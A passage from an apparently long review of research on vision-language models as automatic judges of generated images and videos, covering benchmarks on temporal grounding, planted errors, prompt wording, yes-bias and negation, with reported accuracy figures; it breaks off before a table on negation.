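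Temporal anomalies matter most for judging animation. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only 30.6% of them, such as cuts and shuffled frames, compared with 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects and changed colours. Using a larger model didn't improve temporal detection. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the spatial score rose from 19.3% to 56.2%, while the temporal score stayed just under 3%. In one example, a video of a burning candle runs backwards, so the wax rises and the candle grows, but the model described a candle melting.

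### Where the visual evidence is lost

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to extract the evidence or ignored it. To find out, REVEAL examined the internals of Qwen models, whose weights are public. At successive stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple classifier was trained to read one fact from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the fact is present at that stage in an easily readable form.

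The classifier identified camera motion with at most 39.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The encoder hardly captured the motion, and changing the prompt cannot restore information that the encoder leaves out.

The pattern was different for playback direction. At the encoder, the classifier distinguished forward from backward 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model but only 51.4% at the eighteenth. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the direction and later overrides it with a learned expectation about the event. In the language model, however, the classifier read only the last visual token, so other tokens may have retained some of the information.

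The cross-frame probe also suggests that the problem lies in the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder nearly averages neighbouring frames, then passes no information between the resulting groups. In one test, a line ran from one group of frames into the next, and the model had to say where it led. The model failed even when the line was 10 pixels wide, though it could follow a line across a similar boundary within a group.

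Another experiment supports the same conclusion without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human participants saw a picture cut into quarters, shown either one after another or together in a grid. The model scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, while people scored 84% and 96%. Both formats used the same quarters, so the difference comes from having to combine them over time.

Leading text weakened the influence of the video much more directly. In an example from the earlier workshop version of *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, the prompt contains an omelette recipe that ends with serving, then asks for the last action in the video. The researchers compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to possible next words when it received a real video and when it received random noise. They measured the difference with KL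 divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 1.98 with a neutral question but only 0.10 with a leading one, which means the model's predictions were nearly the same whether it received the video or noise.

The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. When the prompt contained a false claim, Qwen models gave less weight to the video, especially in the late layers. The drop was nearly three times as large in models that had also been trained to follow instructions, and these models rejected fewer false claims. These measurements don't prove that the drop in attention causes the errors, and nobody can run the same tests on closed models such as Gemini. Closed models failed in similar ways on the blank-video and false-statement tests, but their internal reasons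 may be different.

### False claims about movement

Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *MotionHalluc*, tested movement with 553 pairs of fitness videos. Each pair shows two people doing the same exercise slightly differently. For each pair, someone with experience in sports training wrote instructions, such as to bend the legs more, that would make the first performance more like the second.

The benchmark turns these instructions into questions about direction, body part and order. Direction questions test whether the model can classify an instruction as right or wrong. Each is asked twice, first with the two videos in their original order and then with them swapped, which makes the instruction wrong. Body-part questions offer a correct instruction and a wrong one, which either reverses the movement of the same joint or misdescribes another joint. Order questions require the model to match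 a short clip from one video to whichever of three clips from the other shows the same phase of the exercise.

Guo and colleagues then gave the tested model measurements along with the videos. Their software reconstructs a moving 3D skeleton from each video and aligns the two skeletons in time. A language model reads the instruction, without seeing the videos, and chooses what to measure and when, for example the angle of the knee at the lowest point of a squat. A program then computes the values for both people.

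| Question | Chance | Gemini 3 Flash | With measurements | Qwen3.5-plus | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, original order | 50% | 91.5% | 81.8% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Direction, videos swapped | 50% | 38.7% | 83.5% | 38.1% | 79.7% |
| Body part | 50% | 83.5% | 89.8% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| Phase of the movement | 33% | 53.1% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

Without measurements, both models accepted most of the instructions even when the videos were swapped, which made the instructions wrong. Much of the 90% result in the original order therefore came from a tendency to accept sensible-sounding advice. A test that used only correct instructions would have made the models look competent at judging direction.

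The gain came from the measured values. Reminding Qwen3.5-plus which joints and angles to look at changed its average score only slightly, from 71.3% to 70.8%, while giving it the measurements raised the average to 83.7%. The measurements didn't have to be perfect, since values from professional motion capture gave almost the same average, 83.0%.

This fits the account of weak evidence, because Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-plus could reason about a difference in knee angle once they had it as a number, but could not reliably get that number from the video. Measurements aren't always enough, though. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B accepted 98% of the instructions in the direction test without them and almost 100% with them, so its answers on that test depended very little on either the videos or the numbers. The method is also slow. It took about 163 seconds to reconstruct one pair on the researchers'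 hardware, and they tested it only on indoor exercises.

### Why a judge is especially exposed

A judge's prompt normally contains the request, which describes what a correct output would show. In the running example, the judge receives a description in which the circle touches the square and "only then" does the square turn, and it must determine whether the output shows this. The omelette prompt likewise contains the expected sequence of events, along with a question about the video.

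Ordinary experience supports the same answer, because objects usually start to move after something hits them. If the square turns a fifth of a second early, the frames are the only evidence against the expected order, and they may hardly show the error. A checklist doesn't remove the problem, because its questions usually repeat the request and the expected answer is "yes". REVEAL didn't test models as judges, so applying its results to grading is an inference, but the conditions are very similar.

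A VLM judge may also share the generator's bias toward ordinary events. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about prompts for implausible scenes, such as a barking cat or a shattered glass that puts itself back together. A video generator trained on ordinary footage tends to produce something closer to the ordinary event. The judge has learned from similar material, so it may reward the result for looking plausible without checking whether it matches the prompt.

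Tilak and colleagues base this argument on other research, including REVEAL, and did not test it themselves. They instead measured how five generators handled 100 such prompts. Two people answered all the questions about the videos because the researchers distrusted VLM judges. On average, the generators passed 90% of the checks on the subject but only 59% of those on the action.

Shared expectations could also lead a judge to pass a wrong video or fail a correct one. Suppose the prompt asks for a glass that reassembles, but the generator shows one shattering. A judge that scores plausibility may pass the video. A judge that describes the event it expects will report shattering, which happens to be true, and rightly fail the video. But if the generator does show the glass reassembling, the second judge may still report shattering and fail a correct video. Finding out which error is more common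 would require running VLM judges on both kinds of video and comparing their answers with people's.

When a prompt asks for something ordinary, both the prompt and everyday experience suggest that the correct event happened, so a judge that relies on either will tend to pass faulty videos.

### Judges that prefer the more detailed answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) provides direct evidence about judging. In it, models compared two written answers to a question about an image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across the six models in this comparison and two benchmarks, adding the image never raised accuracy by more than about four percentage points.

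That alone doesn't prove that the judges ignored the image, because in many pairs the text may be enough to identify the better answer. Zou and colleagues therefore divided the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning it offered more explanation, context or detail. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 79.9% and 39.3%.

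The benchmark hides much of this weakness because the less informative answer is better in only 32% of its pairs. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than guessing. Length explains only part of the bias. When the researchers padded the shorter answers without adding information, the gap between GPT-4o's two scores narrowed from 59 percentage points to 45.

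In one example, a model judged two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the picture didn't show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The model chose the invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the picture contained no sign with the name. It could get the relevant information from the picture, but didn't use it when comparing the answers.

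One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then compare both candidates with its own answer. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3% to 31.8%, but overall accuracy fell slightly because the judge began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out. Accuracy improved more when the judge corrected both candidates against the image, merged the corrected versions into one reference and compared each candidate with it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8%, though its accuracy on the misleading pairs was still only 45.3%.

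These judges compared text, so the results don't show that a judge would choose a more detailed picture or animation. The results apply most directly to systems in which a model chooses between written descriptions or explanations of a video. A simple check for other judges is to replace the image with a black or unrelated one, as some tests in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) do. If a judge still reports that the circle touched the square before the turn, that report did not come from the animation.

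## How often do model judges miss errors planted on purpose?

Planted errors show whether a judge notices a particular fault, while replacing a picture with a black one shows whether it uses its visual input at all.

Planted errors show more clearly than agreement with human graders whether a judge notices faults, because correct outputs tend to be good in other ways too. A generator that puts the circle in the right place probably also draws a cleaner circle, so a judge that responds only to clean drawing will often agree with people. With a planted error, both versions look equally clean and the experimenter knows which one is wrong, so a judge that prefers the correct one has presumably seen the fault. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea in their matched grid-world runs.

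The experimenter also chooses which errors to plant, and a real generator may make errors that are easier or harder to see. The miss rate on planted errors therefore doesn't predict how many of a real generator's faulty outputs the judge will miss.

### Faults in still images

Khan and colleagues published FOCUS, a benchmark built this way, in April 2026. For the image half, Google's image generator Gemini 3 Pro Image made pictures from 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then received each picture and generated an instruction for planting a certain kind of fault, such as moving a knife from the right of a basket to the left, and the image generator made the edit. This half has 1,844 faulty pictures and 519 edits that human reviewers considered harmless. The other half consists of written answers about images, with 1,253 faults and 473 harmless edits.

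Four models served as judges, each at its highest reasoning setting. The figures below are the shares of faulty pictures that count as misses.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, plain prompt | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| One picture, named criteria | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| One picture and a reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
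| Two pictures, plain prompt | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Two pictures, named criteria | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

Roughly half the faults had no effect on the score when judges saw one picture at a time with a plain prompt. Even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro comparing two pictures on named criteria, missed more than one fault in six. The same judges missed a smaller share of the faults in written answers, 32% to 44% with the plain single-answer prompt and 12% to 16% when they compared two answers on named criteria.

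All four judges are older than the models that did best on charts in late 2026, so newer judges may miss fewer faults.

### Spatial and physical faults

Khan and colleagues sorted the picture faults into four groups. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch, both in single-answer scoring and in pairwise comparison. In one example, a heavy bowling ball rests on a trampoline whose fabric stays flat. In another, a rainbow enters a glass prism and white light comes out, the reverse of what the prompt requested. Both pictures contain every object in their prompts, so a judge that only looks for the objects will find nothing wrong.

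Errors in scene coherence, which include clashes of style such as a photorealistic person in a flat cartoon, were the easiest to detect. Lettering errors were particularly hard to detect for judges that had a reference picture, which is surprising because the reference showed the correct spelling.

Khan and colleagues also say that the judges are particularly weak at catching fine-grained spatial errors. Their group averages don't isolate these errors, because the same group also includes wrong objects, colours and counts. In one example, the prompt is for an apple in a basket, with a silver knife on the table "strictly to the right of the basket". In the faulty picture, the same knife lies on the same table, but to the left of the basket.

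*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that image generators had made themselves, rather than planted ones. The pictures came from prompts that require factual knowledge. A judge answered a checklist of questions about each picture, and the paper quotes its reasons. On 480 pictures that people had also labelled, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 80% of the failed checks in its first run and 74% in a second, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 73% and GPT-5.5 caught 69%. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's first run, misses outnumbered false alarms by nearly three to one. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from FOCUS, because the checklist directed the judge to a specific detail and often hinted at what a correct picture would show.

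Two of the misjudged pictures involve position. In the first, the judge had to check whether a bride's back was facing a group of women. It passed the picture, writing that the bride had her back to the audience and that the women in the background were looking toward her. But the "audience" was the person looking at the picture, so the bride was facing the women in the background and the check should have failed.

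The second picture was a graph of a curve with two foci, fixed points that help define its shape. The checklist required the foci to be labelled (√5, 0) and (−√5, 0) and marked on the horizontal axis between 2 and 3 and between −2 and −3. The judge passed the picture, saying the markers were correctly placed at about ±2.236. According to Yu and colleagues, it had misread their positions. Since √5 is about 2.236, the judge could have taken that number from the question without measuring anything.

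Their list of failures also includes misread text and mistakes about structure. Some verdicts were too lenient about duplicates. The judge passed a check once it found one correct instance, even if the picture also contained incorrect ones. In the running example, such a judge might pass an animation with two squares if one of them turned at the right moment. Other verdicts were too strict, especially about lettering. The judge failed one picture because the writing on a sailor's chart was gibberish, although it was only decoration.

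### Criteria, references and more reasoning

Naming the criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and agreement with the prompt, had a large effect on miss rates in FOCUS. GPT-5.4's rate for single pictures fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. A general description of what each score means had little effect by itself, lowering GPT-5.4's rate to 52.3% and raising Claude Opus 4.6's from 53.1% to 56.3%.

Giving the judge a reference picture also helped, though less than having it compare two pictures on named criteria. At first, the reference was the original picture that the editing model had altered to add the fault, so the two were supposed to differ only in that fault. Khan and colleagues then tried a different correct picture for the same prompt. Gemini's miss rate fell from about 22% to 16%, and Qwen3.5's from 28% to 17%.

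They conclude that judges of images benefit from references that look different but are also correct. However, the lower miss rate with these references doesn't prove that the judges noticed more faults. The prompt told the judge to rate how closely the picture matched the reference, and a miss meant giving the faulty picture full marks. A reference that looks different gives the judge a reason to withhold full marks from any picture, including a correct one. Testing correct pictures against the same references would show whether the judges noticed more faults or just gave full marks less often.

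More reasoning did not reliably help. It helped when the judges scored written answers one at a time, but when they scored single pictures, a medium reasoning setting worked best and the highest led to more misses. In pairwise comparisons, higher settings generally made the results worse for both pictures and written answers. The cause is unclear because the models' full reasoning wasn't available, but the results for pictures are consistent with what Kancheti and colleagues found about spatial questions.

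Judges sometimes described a mistake in their explanation but left the score unchanged. To count such cases, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the Gemini judge's explanations and report whether they mentioned any mistake. Including these cases raised the number of detected faults only slightly, mostly in single-answer scoring. Even this increase may be overstated, because an explanation could mention some other mistake and overlook the planted one.

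### When neither picture is wrong

The harmless edits show how often a judge reacts when it shouldn't. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these are the shares of edits that affected the verdict:

| Set-up | Real faults | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, plain prompt | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| One picture, named criteria | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| One picture and a reference | 78.3% | 69.6% |
| Two pictures, plain prompt | 68.5% | 72.9% |
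| Two pictures, named criteria | 82.3% | 85.8% |

In pairwise comparisons, harmless edits affected the verdict more often than real faults did. This was also true of all four judges with every pairwise prompt in the image test. One judge picked the good picture 82% of the time, but it also picked a winner about 86% of the time when neither picture was worse. A developer who used such comparisons to check a new version of an animation would be told that one version was worse nearly every time, whether or not anything had broken.

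Some of those preferences may be reasonable, because the criteria included image quality and an edit can make a picture less attractive without contradicting the prompt. But a developer can't use such a preference to determine whether the square turned too early.

With single-answer scoring, the judges distinguished real faults from harmless edits only weakly. With the plain prompt, Gemini changed its score for 53.8% of the faults and 45.3% of the harmless edits. Naming the criteria raised both figures by similar amounts, so it mostly made Gemini more likely to change its score whether or not the edit was a fault. Across all four judges and all single-answer prompts, the difference between the two figures was 5 to 14 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the faulty and harmless edits come from different pictures. Chance probably also explains some of the score changes.

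### What counts as a miss

The single-answer prompts in FOCUS use a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a fault lowers a judge's rating of a picture from 4.4 to 3.6. If the judge rounds to whole numbers, it gives a 4 both times, and the benchmark counts a miss. An unchanged score therefore shows that the fault lowered the rating by less than a point, if at all, but the judge may still have detected it. Rounding probably explains only a small part of the misses, because if the judges had detected many of these faults, their explanations should have mentioned more of them.

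The measure can also make a judge look better than it is, because it counts any change in the score as a detected error, even a rise. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would miss only the 20% of errors where its two scores happened to match, a lower miss rate than that of any real judge scoring single pictures without a reference. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that chose at random would miss about half the errors, so the miss rates for the two formats are not directly comparable.

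The ranking of the four judges is less certain than the finding that all of them miss many faults, because Google's models drew the pictures, proposed the faults and made the edits, and one of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also a Google model. It had the lowest miss rate in nearly every image set-up. Judging pictures and faults from its own model family may have given it an advantage, but it was also supposed to propose subtle faults and could have chosen ones it tends to overlook.

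The editing itself may also reveal the answer. The unedited picture is the right choice in every faulty pair, and an editing model may soften textures or shift colours outside the area it was supposed to change. A judge could therefore score well by choosing the picture without these traces, even without detecting the fault. The high reaction rates to harmless edits are consistent with this.

In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) checked for such traces in their own test of nine judges. Their control accounted for the marks left by the editing tool while keeping the relevant fact the same. On a scale from −1 to 1, this correction moved the scores by an average of 0.025 for eight of the judges and 0.040 for the ninth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so editing traces mattered little in that test. However, the test set relied heavily on charts and diagrams, and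 the judges were grading text, so the traces could matter more in FOCUS.

In one experiment, researchers gave each judge a picture and written reasoning that contained one false claim about it. They then edited the picture to make the claim true, which should have changed the verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, the judge might have ignored the picture, or it might have used the picture but failed to detect the edit.

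To separate these possibilities, Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether the judge scored a correct text above the false one when shown the original picture. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision did so every time. Yet the edits changed its verdicts no more often than merely re-encoding the picture did. Someone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the model ignored the images.

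The same uncertainty applies to FOCUS. A judge may miss a moved knife because it can't make out the knife's position, or because it detects the position but gives it no weight. An enlarged crop is likely to help only in the first case.

### Order and motion in long videos

FOCUS contains no video, so it can't show how well judges notice timing errors. *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in videos made by people. The videos averaged 19 minutes, and the longest ran for nearly three hours. Each was divided into short captioned clips, and the combined captions served as the prompt. Software altered some of the clips, typically five, to make a faulty version of each video. The judge then saw both versions and had to say which was better in one named respect.

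Five crowd workers checked each pair. The researchers kept a pair only if no worker considered the planted error a complete failure and more workers rated it a clear success than a partial one. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, 2,472 of the 4,239 pairs passed.

In this table, the last column gives the best result among eight automatic systems, which include GPT-5. Guessing would give 50%.

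| Planted error | People | GPT-5 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 96.5% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Lower resolution | 91.8% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Wrong visual style | 95.2% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Replaced background | 95.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Erased objects | 86.6% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Changed colours | 96.8% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Frozen motion | 95.9% | 35.3% | 52.7% |
| Missing clips | 84.7% | 51.3% | 57.4% |
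| Left and right mirrored | 88.2% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Clips in the wrong order | 86.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

GPT-5 did well on errors visible in a single frame, and it beat people at spotting replaced backgrounds. It did no better than guessing on errors in the order of events.

GPT-5's score of 35.3% on frozen motion doesn't measure whether it can recognize motion. The videos were too long for GPT-5 to receive every frame, so software gave it only the centre frame of each clip. The researchers had frozen clips by repeating the middle frame, so GPT-5 received almost the same still from the moving and frozen versions. With no evidence either way, it should have scored about 50%. The lower score may be a side effect of the procedure, for example if the software that looked for clip boundaries divided the moving version differently.

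Frame selection is a weaker explanation for missed errors in the order of clips. The researchers moved five consecutive clips to random positions, and one frame from each clip should usually be enough to reveal the new sequence. But GPT-5 had to match those frames with a prompt that averaged about 58,000 characters. Its accuracy on order tended to fall as the videos got longer (rank correlation −0.49), so the amount of material was probably part of the problem. Turning the videos into written descriptions first did not help GPT-5, which then scored 43.5%.

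For the spatial errors, the software mirrored clips whose captions mentioned left or right. Mirroring changes the whole frame and reverses any writing in it, so it should be easier to notice than a small shift in one object's position. GPT-5 chose the correct version 59.7% of the time, compared with 88.2% for people.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because Matsuda and colleagues kept only pairs in which people could clearly see the error. This filtering made little difference to how the automatic systems compared with one another. The researchers also had no long generated videos good enough to test. On short clips, the automatic systems ranked similarly on planted errors and on real generated videos (correlation 0.83), but this check covered only how well the video matched the prompt overall.

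Judges can miss errors of order even in short sequences. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) swapped steps in picture sequences of recipes, such as the four steps of frying an egg. They tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Critic. The models gave similarly high scores to correct and shuffled sequences when scoring them one at a time. Asking them to choose between the two versions didn't solve the problem, because they were right only about half the time. Larger models might do better on sequences this short.

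## How much does a verdict depend on the wording and presentation of the question?

A good judge's verdict stays the same when only the presentation changes, for example when the question is reworded or a little noise is added to the frames. Testing for this complements planted-error tests, which change what happens in the picture or clip and so should change the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two requirements in a principle they call state-conditional invariance, which their grid-world benchmark, GridWM-Judge, is designed to test. Let S be what actually happened, Φ the way the evidence is presented, and Ŷ the judge's verdict. The principle is

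Ŷ ⊥ Φ | S,

or "Ŷ is independent of Φ, given S". Written as probabilities, P(Ŷ = pass | S, Φ) = P(Ŷ = pass | S). If you already know what happened, knowing how the judge was shown it doesn't help you predict the verdict. In the running example, a judge should be equally likely to fail the clip with the early turn whether the prompt asks "Did the square wait for the circle?" or "Did the square stay still until the circle arrived?"

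A judge that marks every clip as failed satisfies this formula perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues also require the judge to pass a successful run and fail the matching unsuccessful one.

### One change that turns success into failure

The benchmark has six kinds of grid world. In one, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In the paired failure, the goal has been moved or removed beforehand, so the agent opens the door as before but never reaches the goal. In another grid world, the agent sees an object and later has to choose which of two objects matches it. Swapping those two objects makes the same choice wrong.

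The judge sees a storyboard of important frames. In the main test, the prompt doesn't state the goal. The judge gets a successful run as a reference, works out the goal from it and then judges a different run. These are the results on 432 pairs:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 93% | 9% |
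| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tossing a coin for each run would get both runs in a pair right 25% of the time, so GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than chance. Its rates imply that it accepted both runs in about 40% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted neither run in about 85% of pairs.

Difficulty in working out the goal doesn't fully explain these scores. In a similar test on 442 pairs, where the prompt stated the goal, GPT-5.4 got both runs right 31% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4%.

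### Why a judge that always says "fail" looks stable

A judge that fails every clip gives the same verdict however the question is worded, and one that fails nearly every clip is almost as consistent. If a judge outputs "fail" at random 95% of the time, regardless of the clip, two of its verdicts on the same clip will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%.

An earlier abstract on the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, reports that among 13 models, the weaker ones nearly always gave a default verdict, while the stronger ones followed events more closely but changed their verdicts more easily when only the presentation changed. Someone who chose a judge for its consistency alone could therefore end up with a weaker model.

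Before interpreting a judge's stability, Zhang and colleagues therefore flag it if it accepts fewer than 10% of successful runs. GPT-5.4 fell below that threshold in their first test, but the test had only 18 successful runs. It accepted 52% on the 442 pairs with a stated goal, so the first test is a poor guide to its general behavior.

### Pixels or written facts

A wrong verdict may come from misreading the frames or from drawing the wrong conclusion from them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave two judges the same 98 pairs as frames, as a written list of facts about the run, and as both. The list left out the goal, the reward and whether the run had succeeded.

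| Evidence | GPT-5.4, both correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0.469 | 0.602 |
| Written facts | 0.765 | 0.929 |
| Frames and written facts | 0.765 | 0.990 |

Much of the difficulty therefore lies in getting the facts out of the pixels. However, the written facts also made the goal easier to identify. GPT-5.4 identified it correctly 41% of the time from frames and 91% from the written list, so seeing the run better doesn't fully explain the improvement. GPT-5.4's gain is also less certain to carry over to other kinds of grid world, because the confidence interval includes zero when the analysis treats whole environments as the units.

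Even with the written facts, GPT-5.4 misjudged at least one run in 23.5% of pairs. Misread pixels can't explain those errors, so the model must have inferred the wrong goal, applied the right one incorrectly or made some other mistake in reasoning. Giving a judge the exact times and coordinates from an animation would help, but GPT-5.4 might still reach the wrong verdict. The simulator doesn't need this reasoning because it applies a fixed rule for success.

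### Layout, noise and the order of frames

The evidence that presentation alone changes verdicts is weaker. In one comparison, the judges received the same frames either as a single storyboard or as separate images. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successful runs with the storyboard and 78% with separate images, while Qwen3-8B went from 67% to none. Averaged over ten models, the share of pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 16% to 34%, although the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.063). The two versions also used different prompt wording and were run at different times, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the layout.

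Zhang and colleagues also added mild noise, adjusted the colours and contrast, or reversed the order of the frames, making 1,080 matched comparisons for each change. Reversing the frames turned a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right in 21% of cases, compared with 12% for noise and 9% for colour and contrast. The verdicts that became wrong were mostly offset by those that became right, so accuracy moved by about four percentage points at most.

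The researchers then divided the data into 180 comparisons. With that many, about nine would look significant at the usual 5% level even if presentation had no effect. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison, and none of the 180 was significant. A separate check on 101 groups of runs also found nothing significant after correction.

Each of the 180 comparisons had only about 18 pairs and could have detected only a large effect, so presentation may still affect verdicts. The individual changes don't prove that it does, since some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same input twice. None of these comparisons tested wording.

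### Asking for a different kind of answer

The clearest evidence on prompts comes from an experiment that kept the runs, images and their order the same and changed only the requested answer: a direct verdict, a verdict in a structured format, or a structured answer with a rationale.

| Judge and prompt | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 83% | 54% | 37% |
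| GPT-5.4, structured verdict | 70% | 52% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, structured rationale | 45% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 26% | 94% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, structured verdict | 69% | 82% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, structured rationale | 52% | 80% | 37% |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a rationale made it accept far fewer successes and reject far more failures, but the share of pairs of runs with both verdicts correct barely changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the structured verdict more than doubled that share, and adding a rationale then removed about half of that gain.

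So the best prompt for one judge was the worst of the three for the other. One response is to fit the criteria to each judge, as JudgeFit does in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026). A developer who changes the model behind a judge has to at least retest the prompt.

Adding a reference example can also change how strict a judge is. In a test with 100 pairs from simulated indoor scenes, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 57% of failures without a reference run and only 21% with one. GPT-5.4 also became more lenient, and both models got fewer pairs right. References helped the picture judges tested by Khan and colleagues, but those references showed a correct picture for the same prompt, while in this test the judge had to infer the goal from a different run.

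The prompt's wording can also suggest a verdict. In some GridWM-Judge prompts, the usual question follows a statement that a run "may show successful progress" or "may contain a failure". In a small test with first-person 3D scenes, an alternative framing lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of six points. These figures come without error margins, so they are only suggestive.

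### Yes-bias

Yes-bias is the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures it with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The bias is the difference between how often the model answers "yes" and how often "yes" is correct. The study also counts the pairs in which both answers are correct, because a model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right but none of the pairs.

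This bias inflates checklist scores. Suppose an animation meets three of its four requirements, and the judge says "yes" to half of the questions whose correct answer is "no". If the judge makes no other errors, the average score over many such animations will be 0.875 instead of 0.75.

*DEPICT* (2026) found that image metrics tend to bunch their scores at the top when the expected answer to every question is "yes". One such metric, DSG, gave 31% to 41% of items a perfect score, which makes it impossible to rank those items. Some of the images may have deserved a perfect score, so the bunching isn't a direct measure of yes-bias. DEPICT derives the expected answers from the caption and allows them to be "no", and its scores are much more spread out.

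The direction of the bias varies between models. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA and Qwen favoured "yes" on a set of paired questions and images, but after further training they leaned toward "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text-only models leaned toward "no" even when "no" meant agreement. A developer therefore can't correct for yes-bias by assuming that every judge is too lenient, and has to test the judge both on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct.

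### WorldJen's questionnaires

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) replaced yes/no questions with scores from 1 to 5 in *WORLDJEN*. They argue that a model asked "Is the physics correct?" tends to say "yes" unless the failure is catastrophic, and that a scale lets it mark down smaller faults.

For each video prompt, a language model writes ten questions on each of up to 16 aspects of quality, such as spatial relationships or physical mechanics. Some questions are about expected events, and others are about likely failures or subtle inconsistencies. Gemini 3 Flash then answers them from the video's frames, without seeing the original prompt. The resulting ranking of six video generators matched the human raters' ranking, but the generators fell into three clearly separated groups, which made the ranking easier to reproduce.

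The scale has not been proven to reduce yes-bias. A direct test would give the same judge the same questions in yes/no form and on the scale, but Inbasekar and colleagues don't report one. They compare WorldJen with another benchmark, VBench, but six of the seven VBench measures they used come from an older version that relies on specialized image-analysis tools instead of yes/no questions. WorldJen's scores also bunch near the top on some aspects, such as colour harmony, where all six generators scored between 4.59 and 4.86.

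In the questionnaires, Inbasekar and colleagues found cases in which the judge gave the same observable fact a 5 under one phrasing and a 1 under another. They call such contradictions rare because only 43 of 4,716 sets of ten answers, or 0.9%, had a variance above 4. Physical mechanics and spatial relationships had the most contradictions.

That threshold is too high to count contradictions. Ten scores reach it only if they split almost evenly between 1 and 5. Nine 5s and one 1 have a variance of 1.6, even though the 1 may contradict one of the 5s. But the ten questions cover different details, so an even split may just mean that the video got half of them right. The true rate of contradictions could be higher or lower than 0.9%.

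The verdict also depends on which frames the judge receives. For physical mechanics and several other aspects, the judge receives frames only from about the first two seconds of the clip. If the circle reaches the square in the fourth second, the collision can't affect the physical mechanics score, whatever the wording of the questions.

Judges also use the scoring scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions about 120 of the videos and scored them about one point lower than Gemini on average. Both judges put the six generators in the same order, so the difference hardly matters for ranking. But Gemini gave four of the generators an average above 4, while Claude gave none more than 3.3, so a pass mark of 4 would produce very different results with the two judges.

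### Negated and opposite questions

Negation has a large effect on some judges. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from three people for each of 600 generated images. The prompts included negated requirements such as "a non-wooden bench". Eight models judged the images, first by answering one question about the whole prompt and then by answering separate questions about each object and requirement. A question about a negated requirement can be worded as "Is the bench wooden?", where "no" means the image meets the requirement, or as "Is the bench non-wooden?", where "yes" does.

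The table gives Cohen's kappa between five of the judges and the human majority.

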